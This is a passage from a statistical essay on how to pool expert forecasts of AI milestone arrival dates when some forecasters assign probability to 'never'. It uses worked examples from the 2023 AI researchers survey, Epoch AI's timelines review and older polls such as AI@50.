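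Angular averaging, which Taylor and Meng proposed, is a less familiar possible repair. It averages the forecasters' curves along lines that slope down from left to right, rather than along horizontal or vertical lines. They developed the method for complete distributions, but a falling line also crosses a curve that levels off, so every forecaster contributes a point. For example, one line that falls by one percentage point a year crosses A's curve in year 13.6 at 68%, B's in year 27.3 at 55%, and C's in year 54.5 at 27%. The average of the three points is year 31.8 at 50%, so the pooled median is 31.8 years. The pooled curve levels off at 73%, the average of the three ceilings.

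This is much better than an infinite date, but the analyst is now free to choose the slope. With lines that fall by a tenth of a point a year, the pooled median is 69 years, and it grows without limit as the lines approach horizontal. Taylor and Meng recommend estimating the angle from past forecasts and outcomes, but a survey about a milestone that can arrive only once has no such record.

### Taking the middle date

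Median pooling only requires putting the dates in order, and "never" goes last. The median of 10 years, 25 years and infinity is 25 years, and replacing infinity with any number of years above 25 would not change it.

In the running example, B's date is the middle one at every probability, so the pool is B's curve, with a median of 25 years and a ceiling of 80%.

Many current forecasts of AI progress report a median of this kind. The aggregate in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is the median of each forecaster's own median. It put human-level machine intelligence, defined by cognitive tasks alone, in 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this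 happening in 2030 or earlier, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong track record) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

With medians, it also doesn't matter whether you pool dates or probabilities, provided the number of forecasters is odd. The median date at each probability and the median probability at each date then give the same curve. Adamczewski relied on this property when he reanalyzed the AI Impacts survey. He believed it was a theorem but had not found a proof, and he invited readers to send him one. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, a 2013 paper by Hora and others, proves the equivalence "under certain conditions". A short argument shows that it also holds for forecasts that put some probability on "never".

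Let the number of forecasters be 2m + 1, and pick any probability p and any date t.

1. The middle probability at date t is at least p exactly when at least m + 1 forecasters have Fᵢ(t) ≥ p.
2. A forecaster has Fᵢ(t) ≥ p exactly when the curve has reached p by date t, which is the same as Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.
3. So the middle probability at t is at least p exactly when at least m + 1 forecasters have Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.
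4. At least m + 1 forecasters have Qᵢ(p) ≤ t exactly when the middle date at p is no later than t.

The two pooled curves have therefore reached the same probabilities by every date, so they are the same curve. The argument holds even if some or all of the dates are infinite, because a forecaster who never reaches p fails the test in step 2 for every t. It also holds if the curves have flat stretches.

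When the number of forecasters is even, the usual convention is to average the two middle values, so it again matters whether we average dates or probabilities. Suppose a fourth forecaster joins who agrees with C in every respect. The four medians are 10, 25, infinity and infinity. The middle two are 25 and infinity, and their average is infinite, so the pooled forecast has no median. If we average probabilities instead, the middle two curves are B's and C's. In year 40 they are at 80% and 20%, so their average is 50% and the pooled median is 40 years.

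An analyst can restore the agreement by always taking the earlier of the two middle dates and the higher of the two middle probabilities, which gives 25 years in both directions. Taking the later date and the lower probability gives no median in either direction. With hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are usually close together, so the convention hardly matters unless the group is evenly split.

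### What happens to a minority's "never"

As t grows, each forecaster's curve approaches its ceiling, so the median probability approaches the median ceiling. With an odd number of forecasters, the pool's never-mass is therefore the median of the individual never-masses. For A, B and C, the median of 0%, 20% and 60% is 20%.

C could raise its never-mass from 60% to 100% without changing the pool. In a group of five where three people are certain of arrival and two are certain it will never happen, the pooled never-mass is 0%. If one of the three becomes certain it will never happen, the pooled never-mass jumps to 100%. A group can therefore be almost evenly divided over whether the milestone is possible and still produce a pooled curve that shows no disagreement.

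The pooled median date has a similar threshold. In an odd-sized group, it exists only if more than half the members have a median date of their own. Suppose B keeps the same 40-year range but lowers the ceiling from 80% to 50%. B's median moves to year 40, and so does the pool's. If B lowers the ceiling to 49%, neither B nor the pool has a median.

Median pooling ignores how extreme an outlying forecast is, and whether that helps depends on why the forecast is an outlier. It helps if C misread the question or typed "never" as a joke, but if C knows of an obstacle that A and B have overlooked, it discards the most useful information in the group. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is better calibrated than averaged probabilities when experts are independent and well calibrated. People who forecast AI milestones tend to read the same papers and news, so their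 independence is doubtful. For single-number forecasts, Wang and colleagues report little consensus on whether the mean or the median is more accurate.

### The 2023 survey with medians in place of means

The largest test of these choices on AI forecasts is Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues had averaged probabilities. Adamczewski wanted to compare that with other methods, including ones that pool years, and he concluded that the ordinary mean of years was hopeless. Years have a lower limit but no upper one, so very large answers dominate the average. The raw answers from the half of the sample that gave dates show how badly:

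| Years until a given chance of the milestone | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 41 | 5 |
| HLMI, 50% | 1,310 | 20 |
| HLMI, 90% | 457,000 | 50 |
| FAOL, 10% | 508,000 | 40 |
| FAOL, 50% | 784,000 | 70 |
| FAOL, 90% | 1,010,000 | 100 |

The team coded each "never" as 100 million years, and the three FAOL means are about what two, three and four such answers would produce. Two people were enough to put the mean for even a 10% chance of FAOL half a million years away. The means depend almost entirely on the number chosen to stand for "never". If the team had used 10 million years instead, each would have been about a tenth as large.

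Averaging can fail even without any "never" answers. The HLMI mean at 50% includes none but is 65 times the median. A single answer of about a million years could account for nearly all of that mean. Cooke found the same pattern in his 49 studies. When he averaged the experts' medians, the average error was 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for the median of their averaged probabilities. The geometric means of the errors were far closer, at 0.63 and 0.43, so a few very large errors must account for most of the difference.

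Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of years but reported numerical and conceptual problems with it. The median was the only method of pooling years he could apply. He compared the median of years with the mean of probabilities for HLMI, FAOL and four individual occupations. In all six cases, the median curve starts below the mean curve, giving later dates at low probabilities, then crosses it and gives earlier dates at high probabilities.

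The running example shows this too. In year 20, the average of the three probabilities is 50% and the median is 40%, because one confident forecaster (A) pulls the average up. In year 40, the average is 67% and the median is 80%, because one doubtful forecaster (C) holds the average down. The median doesn't depend on how extreme A and C are, so it gives a steeper pooled curve and a more certain forecast than the average does.

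For FAOL, the disagreement behind this crossing is extreme. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities from respondents' fitted curves for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority were very low and a few were high. For 2080 and 2100, they formed two big clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. For 2500, a majority were near 100%, but a substantial group was still low enough to pull the average well below that. The HLMI answers were also skewed, but they never formed two clusters.

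A median is unstable when opinion splits into two camps. Suppose 51 people out of 100 give a milestone a 5% chance of happening by 2100 and the other 49 give it 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is 49%. If two people move from the low camp to the high one, the median jumps to 95% while the mean rises only to 51%. The mean matches nobody's forecast, but it changes in proportion to the number of people who change their minds.

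Adamczewski's headline result uses median pooling, and it looks very different from the results with averaged probabilities:

| | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI, averaged probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

(His FAOL median of 2110 is slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

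The largest change is at 80%, where the date moves from 2843 to 2103. Those 740 years can't all be credited to the pooling rule, because Adamczewski also merged the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions before pooling, and resampled the FAOL answers so that the two questions would count equally. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones too, but that barely affected the result.

Merging the HLMI and FAOL answers greatly affects the pooled date. His merged pool reaches 50% in 2073, 50 years after the survey. In the raw answers, FAOL respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years had a median of 10% for 50 years out, and those who gave dates had a median of 70 years, or 2093, for a 50% chance. The median respondent in each half of the FAOL sample was therefore still below 50% in 2073. Median pooling of the FAOL answers alone would give a later date, and the merged pool reaches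 50% by 2073 only because it includes the earlier HLMI answers.

The same raw answers show the effect of the pooling rule alone, because the question stays fixed and no curve is fitted. For FAOL within 50 years, the mean probability was 25% and the median was 10%. For HLMI within 40 years, the mean was 55% and the median was 50%. Switching from the mean to the median therefore lowers the probability by 15 percentage points for FAOL but only 5 for HLMI.

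Adamczewski merged the two questions because he regards them as two wordings of one question, and because readers were already choosing between them. Of seven papers he found that cited either result, six mentioned only HLMI, which has the earlier date. His complaint about how people use the survey is fair, but only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Half the weight in the merged forecast is therefore conditional on that assumption and half is not, which makes any probability of "never" in that forecast hard to interpret.

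He rated the numerical impact of choosing the median as high and his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low", and said he chose it only because it gives the same answer in both directions. He also recommended showing the range of individual curves around the pooled one. For 2103, the year in which the merged pool reaches 80%, the middle half of respondents' probabilities ran from 25% to 100%. A quarter of respondents thus gave the milestone at most a 25% chance by then, and under median pooling they could all have answered "never" without changing the 2103 date.

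## Averaging probabilities and keeping the chance of no arrival

The linear pool, which averages probabilities at each date, handles curves with never-mass in the same way as any others. If the forecasters have weights wᵢ that add up to one, the pooled curve is

F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t)

Every term is a finite number, whatever a forecaster thinks about "never". In the running example, with equal weights, the pool for the first 20 years is

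F(t) = (t/20 + t/50 + t/200)/3 = 0.025t

The pooled probability reaches 50% in year 20, so the pooled median is 20 years. A's curve has reached 100% by then, so the pooled probability rises a third as fast afterward. It reaches 67% in year 40 and levels off at 73% in year 80.

### "Never" as one more outcome

The same pool looks simpler as a list of outcomes, one of which is "never":

| Outcome | A | B | C | Pool |
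|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in years 0–20 | 100% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Arrival in years 20–40 | 0% | 40% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Arrival in years 40–80 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 6.7% |
| Never | 0% | 20% | 60% | 26.7% |

Each pooled figure is the mean of its row, and the pooled column adds up to 100% because the other three columns do. The pooled probability of "never" is therefore the weighted mean of the probabilities the experts give to "never". The pooled probability of any outcome depends only on the probabilities the experts give to that outcome, a property that Neyman (2024) calls eventwise independence in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. An analyst can therefore calculate the pooled chance of "never" without knowing how the experts spread the rest of their probability over the years.

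The pool has a median whenever the average never-mass is below 50%, even if some forecasters don't have one. If the average is exactly 50%, the pool has a median only if its curve reaches its ceiling in some finite year. For the group of C and 999 people certain of arrival within 20 years, averaging dates gave no median, but averaging probabilities gives a median of 10.01 years, about three days later than without C.

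Doubters still affect the linear pool, in proportion to the probability they put on no arrival. If C raised that probability from 60% to 100%, median pooling would give the same curve as before, but the linear pool's median would move from year 20 to year 25 and its probability of no arrival would rise to 40%.

### Forecasts that stop at a horizon

If every forecaster gives probabilities up to the same horizon, the linear pool is exact up to that date, because it doesn't depend on probabilities for later years. Suppose A, B and C had given probabilities only for the next ten years. Their pool would reach 25% by year 10, so the median would be "later than year 10". Likewise, if a survey's questions end at 2100 and its pool reaches 45% by then, the median is "later than 2100". Any specific year would come from the curve the analyst chose for the period after 2100.

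Forecasts can also have different horizons. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) pooled two forecasts of the first hard freeze of autumn in and around Norway, one made up of about 50 weather simulations running to December 31 and the other of 11 simulations running to November 15. In 2010, at the Swedish site of Torsby, three of the 11 shorter simulations ended before any freeze. The team treated these three as censored and fitted a log-normal curve to each forecast. Because a log-normal curve rises to 100%, they could average the two forecasts beyond mid-November. This assumes that a freeze eventually comes, which is reasonable in Sweden. For an AI milestone, the same step would turn all the probability beyond the horizon into late arrival, leaving none for "never".

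An analyst who doesn't want to make that assumption can calculate bounds. Suppose A and B answer in full, but C stops at year 10, after giving a 5% chance of arrival by then. C's probability for later years could be anything from 5% to 100%. If it stays at 5%, the pooled probability reaches 50% in year 22.5. If it rises to 100% immediately after year 10, the pooled probability passes 50% then. The pooled median is therefore between 10 and 22.5 years. The bounds are usually tighter with more forecasters, because one missing answer among n forecasters can change the pooled probability by at most 1/n.

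### How far a small change moves the median

Small disagreements about probability can move a pooled date a long way. Let m be the pooled median, so that F(m) = 0.5, and suppose the curve around m falls by a small amount d. The new median, m + δ, has to satisfy

F(m + δ) − d = 0.5

Over a short distance the curve is nearly straight, so F(m + δ) is about 0.5 + f(m)δ, where f(m) is the curve's slope at the median. Substituting this gives

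δ ≈ d / f(m)

The delay is the fall in probability divided by the curve's slope, so a flatter curve means a longer delay. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives the general form of this relationship, in which the slope of the quantile function at any probability is one over the slope of the cumulative curve at the matching date.

In the running example, the slope of the pooled curve changes at the median, year 20. The curve rises by 2.5 percentage points a year before then and by 0.83 afterward. Lowering the whole curve by one point therefore moves the median 1.2 years later, while raising it by one point moves the median only 0.4 years earlier.

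Real curves can be much flatter. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 survey, the averaged FAOL curve takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 733 years to reach 80%. Each percentage point takes about two years on the first stretch and 24 on the second. The gamma curves behind that average all end at 100%, so they leave no probability on "never". If respondents actually put an average of 10% on "never", and the analyst should have scaled the whole pooled curve down by a tenth, the true median would be the date at which the published curve reaches 55.6%. At two to 24 years per point, that date would fall between about a decade and more than a century after the published median of 2110.

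### Epoch AI's pool of five models

*Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) provides an example of this with real forecasts of transformative or general AI, collected for the research group Epoch AI. The inputs date from 2023 or earlier, so the review is still useful as a record of method but is not a good guide to current timelines. Five of the forecasts came from explicit models, and eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be right.

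| Model | Weight | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors: when the computing power suggested by brains and evolution becomes affordable | 0.50 | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors: how long AI research has gone on without success | 0.28 | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Insights: the rate of major discoveries | 0.03 | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation: when a detailed simulation of a brain becomes possible | 0.03 | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
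| Phase transitions: past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |

Three of the five models have a median after 2100, one of them after 3000. Averaging dates would have required a specific year for each model, and the late years would have dominated the average. Epoch AI averaged the probabilities instead and got a median of 2089.

The weights and the 2100 column are enough to check the result:

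0.50 × 78 + 0.28 × 20 + 0.03 × 15 + 0.03 × 88 + 0.16 × 21 = 51%

Epoch AI's own figure for 2100 is 54%. The gap probably arises because the team averaged gamma curves fitted to each model, and those curves don't pass exactly through the listed points.

When the pooled probability of arrival by 2100 is 51%, a small change in weights can push the median past 2100. Moving 0.05 of weight from biological anchors to semi-informative priors lowers that probability by 0.05 × (78 − 20), or 2.9 points, to 48%, so the median becomes "later than 2100". The same change lowers the published pool's probability from 54% to 51%, which keeps its median before 2100. The published curve rises about four points between its median in 2089 and 2100, so by the sensitivity formula a fall of 2.9 points delays the median by about eight years, to 2097.

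The staff's weights for biological anchors ran from 0.14 to 0.83, a spread far larger than 0.05. Applying each person's weights to the table gives probabilities by 2100 from 33% to 68%. Only three of the eight reach 50%, though two more come within two points. The eight weights for biological anchors in the appendix average 0.52, while the main table has 0.50. Even that difference is larger than the 0.018 of weight that would have to move to semi-informative priors to lower 51% to 50%.

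Counting only the futures in which AI arrives by 2100 has an even larger effect. The conditional median is the date when the pool reaches 25.5%, half of its 51% probability of arrival by 2100. The listed models give a pool of 6% in 2030 and 29% in 2050, so linear interpolation puts that date at about 2047. (Epoch AI's published pool reaches half of its 54% in 2050.) The conditional median is roughly forty years earlier than the unconditional one, although the forecasts and weights are the same.

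Epoch AI justified the linear pool by writing the probability of arrival as a sum over the models, where each term is the probability that a model's assumptions hold times the probability of arrival if they do. This is valid if exactly one model's assumptions hold. Whole brain emulation doesn't fit this condition well, because it is one route to advanced AI and others could be open at the same time. If brain emulation had a 25% chance of producing AI by 2050 and an independent route had a 47% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 60%, higher than any average of the two. However, the brain emulation model hardly affects the pooled result because its weight is 0.03.

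Semi-informative priors is the only model whose published description states a probability for "never". Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, gives "AGI is impossible" an initial weight of 10% in its central estimate. Davidson divides the other 90% equally among three rules that measure research effort by calendar years, researcher-years or computing power. The estimate is therefore a linear pool in which one member gives "never" a probability of 100%. He then updates the weights on the fact that AGI has not arrived, which shifts weight toward the members that gave this the highest probability.

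The running example works the same way. If year 20 passes without the milestone, A was wrong and its weight falls to zero. B had given that outcome a 60% chance and C 90%, so their weights become 40% and 60%. The pooled chance of "never" rises from 26.7% to 53.3%.

Epoch AI removed the probability of no arrival when it fitted a complete gamma curve to Davidson's results. At Davidson's weight of 0.28, the removed probability is at least 2.8 percentage points of the pool. The removal hardly affects the pooled median, because the 20% probability by 2100 already accounts for the chance that arrival is impossible. The removal matters for later dates, such as the pool's 90% date of 3022, which depend on the shape of the fitted curves long after the models' listed probabilities end.

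### Averaging odds instead

The main alternative to averaging probabilities at each date is to take the geometric mean of the odds:

F(t)/(1 − F(t)) = [Π Fᵢ(t)/(1 − Fᵢ(t))]^(1/n)

In the running example this gives 50% when the three odds multiply to one, which happens when

t³ = (20 − t)(50 − t)(200 − t)

The solution is 18.8 years, close to the linear pool's 20, but the curves separate soon afterward. The pooled probability is 52% in year 19, 71% in year 19.9 and 84% in year 19.99. In year 20, A's probability reaches 100%, so A's odds become infinite and the pooled probability jumps to 100%. This would happen even if C raised its probability of "never" to 99.9%. If C gave exactly 0% to arrival by year 20, the product of the odds would be zero times infinity, which is undefined.

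The first argument for averaging odds is that it makes better use of what informed experts know. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has checked under the first bed and another under the second. Each gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Averaging probabilities gives the third bed only 49.98%, though the monster is almost certainly there. The geometric mean gives it 94.6%, because a very low probability, which suggests that an expert knows something, has more influence on the result.

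Averaging log-odds also has a theoretical justification, since in Bayesian reasoning evidence adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds. Neyman shows that if all the experts start from the same prior, averaging their log-odds gives the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence has the average strength of theirs. It also follows that updating before or after pooling gives the same result if everyone receives one more piece of evidence and agrees on its strength. Citing a 2014 study by Satopää and others, Neyman reports that averaging log-odds typically beats the linear pool on real-world data.

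Epoch AI used it for a second group of five forecasts, which were people's overall judgments rather than model outputs. One came from the forecasting team Samotsvety, whose members' answers Epoch AI had pooled the same way. The choice of pooling method made little difference for this group. The published pool gives 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100, and a linear pool with the same weights gives 57% and 85%.

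The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that averaging log odds breaks a basic rule of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Pooling each event separately gives 32.5% three times, which adds up to 97.5% instead of 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but the essay's author replies in the comments that an event's probability then depends on which other events the experts were asked about.

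The chance of "never" has this problem. B and C put it at 20% and 60%. If we pool only these two forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds on "Will it ever arrive?", the chance of "never" is 38%. If we instead take the geometric mean of their probabilities for each of the four outcomes in the earlier table and rescale, it is 46%, and arrival in years 40–80 gets zero because B gave it zero. The chance of "never" changes only because the analyst divided up the years differently. The linear pool gives 40% either way.

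The essay also warns that log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one unreliable source can move their average by any amount. A commenter raised the opposite worry about averaging probabilities. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, the average is about one in a hundred. Another commenter simulated experts who had watched the same information unfold for different lengths of time, and averaging log-odds usually did better. The right choice seems to depend on why the forecasts differ. If the extreme forecasters have seen more, their confidence deserves extra influence, which favors averaging log-odds. If the analyst has several rival theories and doesn't know which is right, averaging probabilities is the natural rule.

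### Capping zeros and ones

Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds on the 2023 survey because, in nearly every year, many respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. A computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds one minus that number to exactly 1, so very confident "yes" forecasts become infinite odds sooner than equally confident "no" forecasts become odds of zero. More precise arithmetic could help with the fitted curves, but not with the answers of 0% or 100% that many respondents typed themselves.

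The usual remedy is to cap extreme probabilities, for example by replacing everything above 99% with 99% and everything below 1% with 1%. This can be defended on the grounds that nobody has the infinitely strong evidence that a literal 100% implies. But the analyst has to choose the cap, and in the running example the choice largely determines the chance of "never":

| Highest probability allowed | Pooled median | By year 20 | Never-mass |
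|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no cap) | 18.8 | 100% | 0% |
| 99.99% | 18.8 | 90% | 3.2% |
| 99.9% | 18.8 | 81% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 18.8 | 66% | 13.5% |
| 90% | 23.0 | 47% | 25.7% |
| Linear pool, no cap | 20.0 | 50% | 26.7% |

A's forecast is the same in every row. Only the analyst's interpretation of "certain" changes, and almost none of the effect appears in the median. The matching lower cap also distorts the early years. With limits of 10% and 90%, the pool starts at 10% today, although all three forecasters start at zero.

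Adamczewski considered the choice of cap too subjective for a headline result. But he found that, for both HLMI and FAOL, the linear pool roughly matched a geometric mean of odds with caps at about one in ten, as it does here. He called that an extreme level of capping, since half the respondents had been asked for their 10% and 90% dates. By that comparison, the linear pool discards a lot of information about who is very sure and who is only fairly sure.

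### Confident skeptics and late dates

Another objection to the linear pool is that a few confident skeptics can determine its late dates. Suppose 80 people out of 100 are certain the milestone will arrive by 2100, and the other 20 are certain it will arrive only after 2800. The pool reaches 80% by 2100. If one of the 80 joins the 20, the pool doesn't reach 80% until after 2800. The survey's 80% date of 2843 for FAOL is similarly late because a sizable minority of the fitted curves stay low for centuries.

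In the invented example, the pooled probability for 2100 fell only from 80% to 79%. One person in a hundred moved it by one point, which is as much influence as one person should have. The date moved by seven centuries because the curve is flat there, and any method that shows how much probability the group leaves for late arrival will produce such a flat stretch. Confident optimists have the same influence over early dates. In the running example, A supplies two-thirds of the 50% probability of arrival by year 20. An analyst with reason to distrust the extremes at both ends can trim probabilities instead of dates, as in the trimmed opinion pool that Wang and colleagues describe. Dropping the highest and lowest probabilities at every date in the running example leaves B's curve.

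A related criticism is that the linear pool is too spread out even when every forecaster is reasonable. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, point out that the pool's extra spread helps if the individual forecasts are too narrow, but makes the pool too wide if they are already well calibrated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) similarly proves that the pool becomes more underconfident as the forecasters disagree more. It also shows that, other things being equal, more disagreement improves the pool's actual score.

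To correct the pooled forecast, Gneiting and Ranjan pass its probabilities through a beta curve, whose two parameters, α and β, can make the forecast sharper. With both set to 2, each pooled probability x becomes 3x² − 2x³. In the running example, 50% stays at 50%, so the median is still 20 years, but the total chance of arrival rises from 73.3% to 82.5% and the chance of "never" falls from 26.7% to 17.5%. Neyman's preferred adjustment, extremizing, moves the pooled forecast further from the prior when the experts have separate evidence. If the prior is 50%, extremizing also leaves the median unchanged but changes the chance of "never".

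Forecasters normally use past results to decide how strong the adjustment should be. In Cunen and colleagues' simulations, methods with three adjustable parameters, including the beta curve, were better calibrated than the linear pool when fitted to 1,000 years of past data. With 20 years, the beta curve made the forecasts too narrow. There are no such data for the arrival of a particular AI milestone, so past results give no reason to prefer a 17.5% chance of no arrival to 26.7%.

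## Leaving out "never": dropped answers and conditional forecasts

Many published arrival dates avoid the problem of "never" by leaving it out of the calculation, and analysts do this in different ways. Deletion drops the "never" answers and pools whatever is left. Conditioning keeps every forecaster. An analyst can condition before pooling, by rescaling each forecaster's curve to end at 100% and then averaging, or after pooling, by averaging the original curves and rescaling the result. For A, B and C, the choice matters a good deal:

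| Procedure | Pooled median (years) |
|---|---|
| Average probabilities and keep "never" | 20.0 |
| Delete C, then average probabilities | 14.3 |
| Average probabilities, then condition | 14.7 |
| Condition each forecaster, then average probabilities | 17.1 |
| Condition each forecaster, then average dates | 23.3 |

The 14.3 years is still an unconditional median, because it includes B's 20% on "never", but deleting C makes it the forecast of a smaller and more confident group. The 23.3 years, an average of three conditional medians, is later than the median of the pool that kept "never". Conditioning makes every date finite, but C's conditional median is 40 years, which contributes 13.3 years to the average.

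### Why the order of conditioning matters

Write each forecaster's curve as Fᵢ(t) = cᵢGᵢ(t), where cᵢ is the ceiling and Gᵢ is the curve given arrival. Conditioning each forecaster and then averaging probabilities gives

Σ wᵢGᵢ(t)

Pooling first gives the curve Σ wᵢcᵢGᵢ(t), which levels off at the average ceiling, c̄ = Σ wᵢcᵢ. Dividing the pooled curve by that ceiling gives

Σ (wᵢcᵢ/c̄) Gᵢ(t)

Both results are averages of the same conditional curves, but pooling first multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gives to arrival. The ceilings of A, B and C are 100%, 80% and 40%, so their equal weights become 45%, 36% and 18% after rescaling. Conditioning first leaves C with a third of the weight on timing, even though C thinks the milestone probably won't arrive.

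Bayes' rule would give the same new weights if the three forecasters were rival theories and we learned that the milestone does arrive. A had called arrival certain and C had called it unlikely, so A gains credibility and C loses some. The update after 20 years without arrival was of the same kind, but it eliminated A and favored C.

At any date, the gap between the two conditional curves is

Cov(cᵢ, Gᵢ(t)) / c̄

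where the covariance, taken with the forecasters' weights, measures whether people with high ceilings also expect early arrival. If everyone has the same ceiling, the gap is zero and the order doesn't matter. In the running example, the most confident forecaster also has the earliest dates, so pooling first gives the higher curve. In year 17.1 it has reached 58%, while the curve from conditioning first is at 50%.

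Pooling first can also give the later median. Suppose C thinks that current methods will either work within ten years or never work, and spreads the same 40% evenly over those ten years. Conditioning first then gives a median of 8.6 years, and pooling first gives 10. C now has the earliest dates, and pooling first gives them less weight than conditioning first does.

Pooling first has the advantage that a reader can multiply the conditional curve by the average ceiling of 73% and recover the average of the three original forecasts, with its median of 20 years. If the analyst conditions first, the same multiplication gives a median of 27.9 years instead.

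Still, C sometimes deserves full weight on timing. For example, C may be an engineer who expects governments to ban the technology permanently. If the ban never comes, C was wrong about politics, which is no reason to trust C's engineering estimates less. The Bayesian method applies one weight to each forecaster's whole forecast, so being wrong about whether the milestone arrives also lowers the weight on the forecaster's estimate of when.

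Conditioning first is awkward when a forecaster very strongly doubts arrival. A forecaster who gives arrival a 0% chance has to be left out, because computing their conditional curve would require dividing zero by zero. One who gives it 0.1% gets full weight. Pooling first avoids this jump, because a forecaster's weight on timing shrinks to zero as their probability of arrival does.

The rescaled geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome gives the same answer whether we condition before or after pooling, because conditioning multiplies each forecaster's probabilities for the remaining outcomes by a constant, which the rescaling removes. The drawback is that a zero from any one forecaster makes the pooled probability zero. In the running example, A gives zero to everything after year 20, including "never", so the pool does too, and its median is 10 years in either order.

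Conditioning on arrival by a horizon also requires choosing the horizon. With a horizon of 40 years, pooling first gives a median of 13.3 years and conditioning first gives 15. With any horizon up to 20 years, both orders give exactly half the horizon, because all three forecasters spread their probability evenly over that period. Reporting a median of five years, given arrival within ten, would be accurate for this group but would reveal almost nothing about what they believe. A distant horizon can also matter. Conditioning Epoch AI's pool of models on arrival by 2100 moved its median about four decades earlier.

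### Deleting answers one date at a time

Surveys that ask for dates usually delete answers separately at each probability, so a forecaster can count toward one date and be missing from the next. If A, B and C gave their dates at 10%, 50% and 90%, an analyst who deleted every "never" would have these numbers left:

| | A | B | C | Median of the remaining dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% likely by | 2 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
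| 50% likely by | 10 | 25 | deleted | 17.5 |
| 90% likely by | 18 | deleted | deleted | 18 |

The group now appears to think that the chance of arrival will climb from 50% to 90% in six months. Even A, the most confident of the three, expects that to take eight years. The 90% dates left after deletion come from the people with the fewest doubts, so the pooled forecast looks too certain as well as too early.

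### The AI@50 votes

AI researchers were answering questions about "never" long before the recent surveys. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, reports on AI@50, a meeting in July 2006 that marked fifty years since the Dartmouth summer project on AI. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, later published three of the results, including the votes on when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought:

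| Answer | Votes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 5 |
| Within 10 years | 11 | 16 |
| Within 25 years | 9 | 25 |
| Within 50 years | 19 | 44 |
| Within 100 years or more | 26 | 70 |
| Never | 19 | 89 |

With "never" placed last, the median of the 89 votes is the 45th, which falls under "100 years or more". Dropping the 19 "never" votes moves the median to "within 50 years", between the 35th and 36th of the remaining 70 votes.

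The jump is less dramatic than it looks, because the 45th vote is the very first one in its category. If a single person had chosen 50 years instead of 100, the median would have been in the 50-year category all along. The share of votes for arrival within 50 years is a steadier measure, and the other two questions allow the same comparison:

| Question | "Never" votes | Within 50 years, all votes | Within 50 years, "never" deleted |
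|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the brain's basic operations | 19 of 89 | 49% | 63% |
| Understanding the brain's architecture | 15 of 110 | 46% | 54% |
| Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 50 of 123 | 19% | 32% |

Deleting the "never" votes also moves the median for the brain's architecture from "more than 50 years" to "between 26 and 50 years". The median for simulating intelligence, the question with by far the most "never" votes, stays in the open-ended category "more than 50 years". But the middle vote moves from the 39th of the 50 votes in that category to the 14th, so deletion would probably have made the median year much earlier if people had given years.

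These votes don't measure how much probability people put on "never", because each person chose only one answer. C would presumably have voted "never" despite giving arrival a 40% chance, while someone with 45% on "never" might have voted for a date. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* also notes that many of the voters were probably college students, and that some may have read the question about simulating intelligence as partly about consciousness. The votes illustrate deletion well but are weak evidence about expert opinion, even in 2006.

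Some doubters may have been dropped from an older poll without any record. Müller and Bostrom reproduce results from a poll of 67 computer scientists that Donald Michie reported in 1973. The figures for human-level computing are 0% for five years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50, which add up to only 62%. The median of the listed answers is in the 50-year group, but it would be beyond 50 years if the missing 38% thought human-level computing would take more than 50 years or never happen. The figures may instead be head counts mislabelled as percentages, in which case only five people are missing and the median stays in the 50-year group whatever they thought.

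### The Müller and Bostrom poll

Müller and Bostrom's own poll, from 2012 and 2013, is a better test because it counted the "never" answers. It counted a machine as HLMI if it could do most professions no worse than a typical person, a lower bar than in the later AI Impacts surveys. The 170 responses, out of 549 possible, came from participants in two sets of AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Respondents assumed no major disruption to science. For each of three probabilities, they chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".

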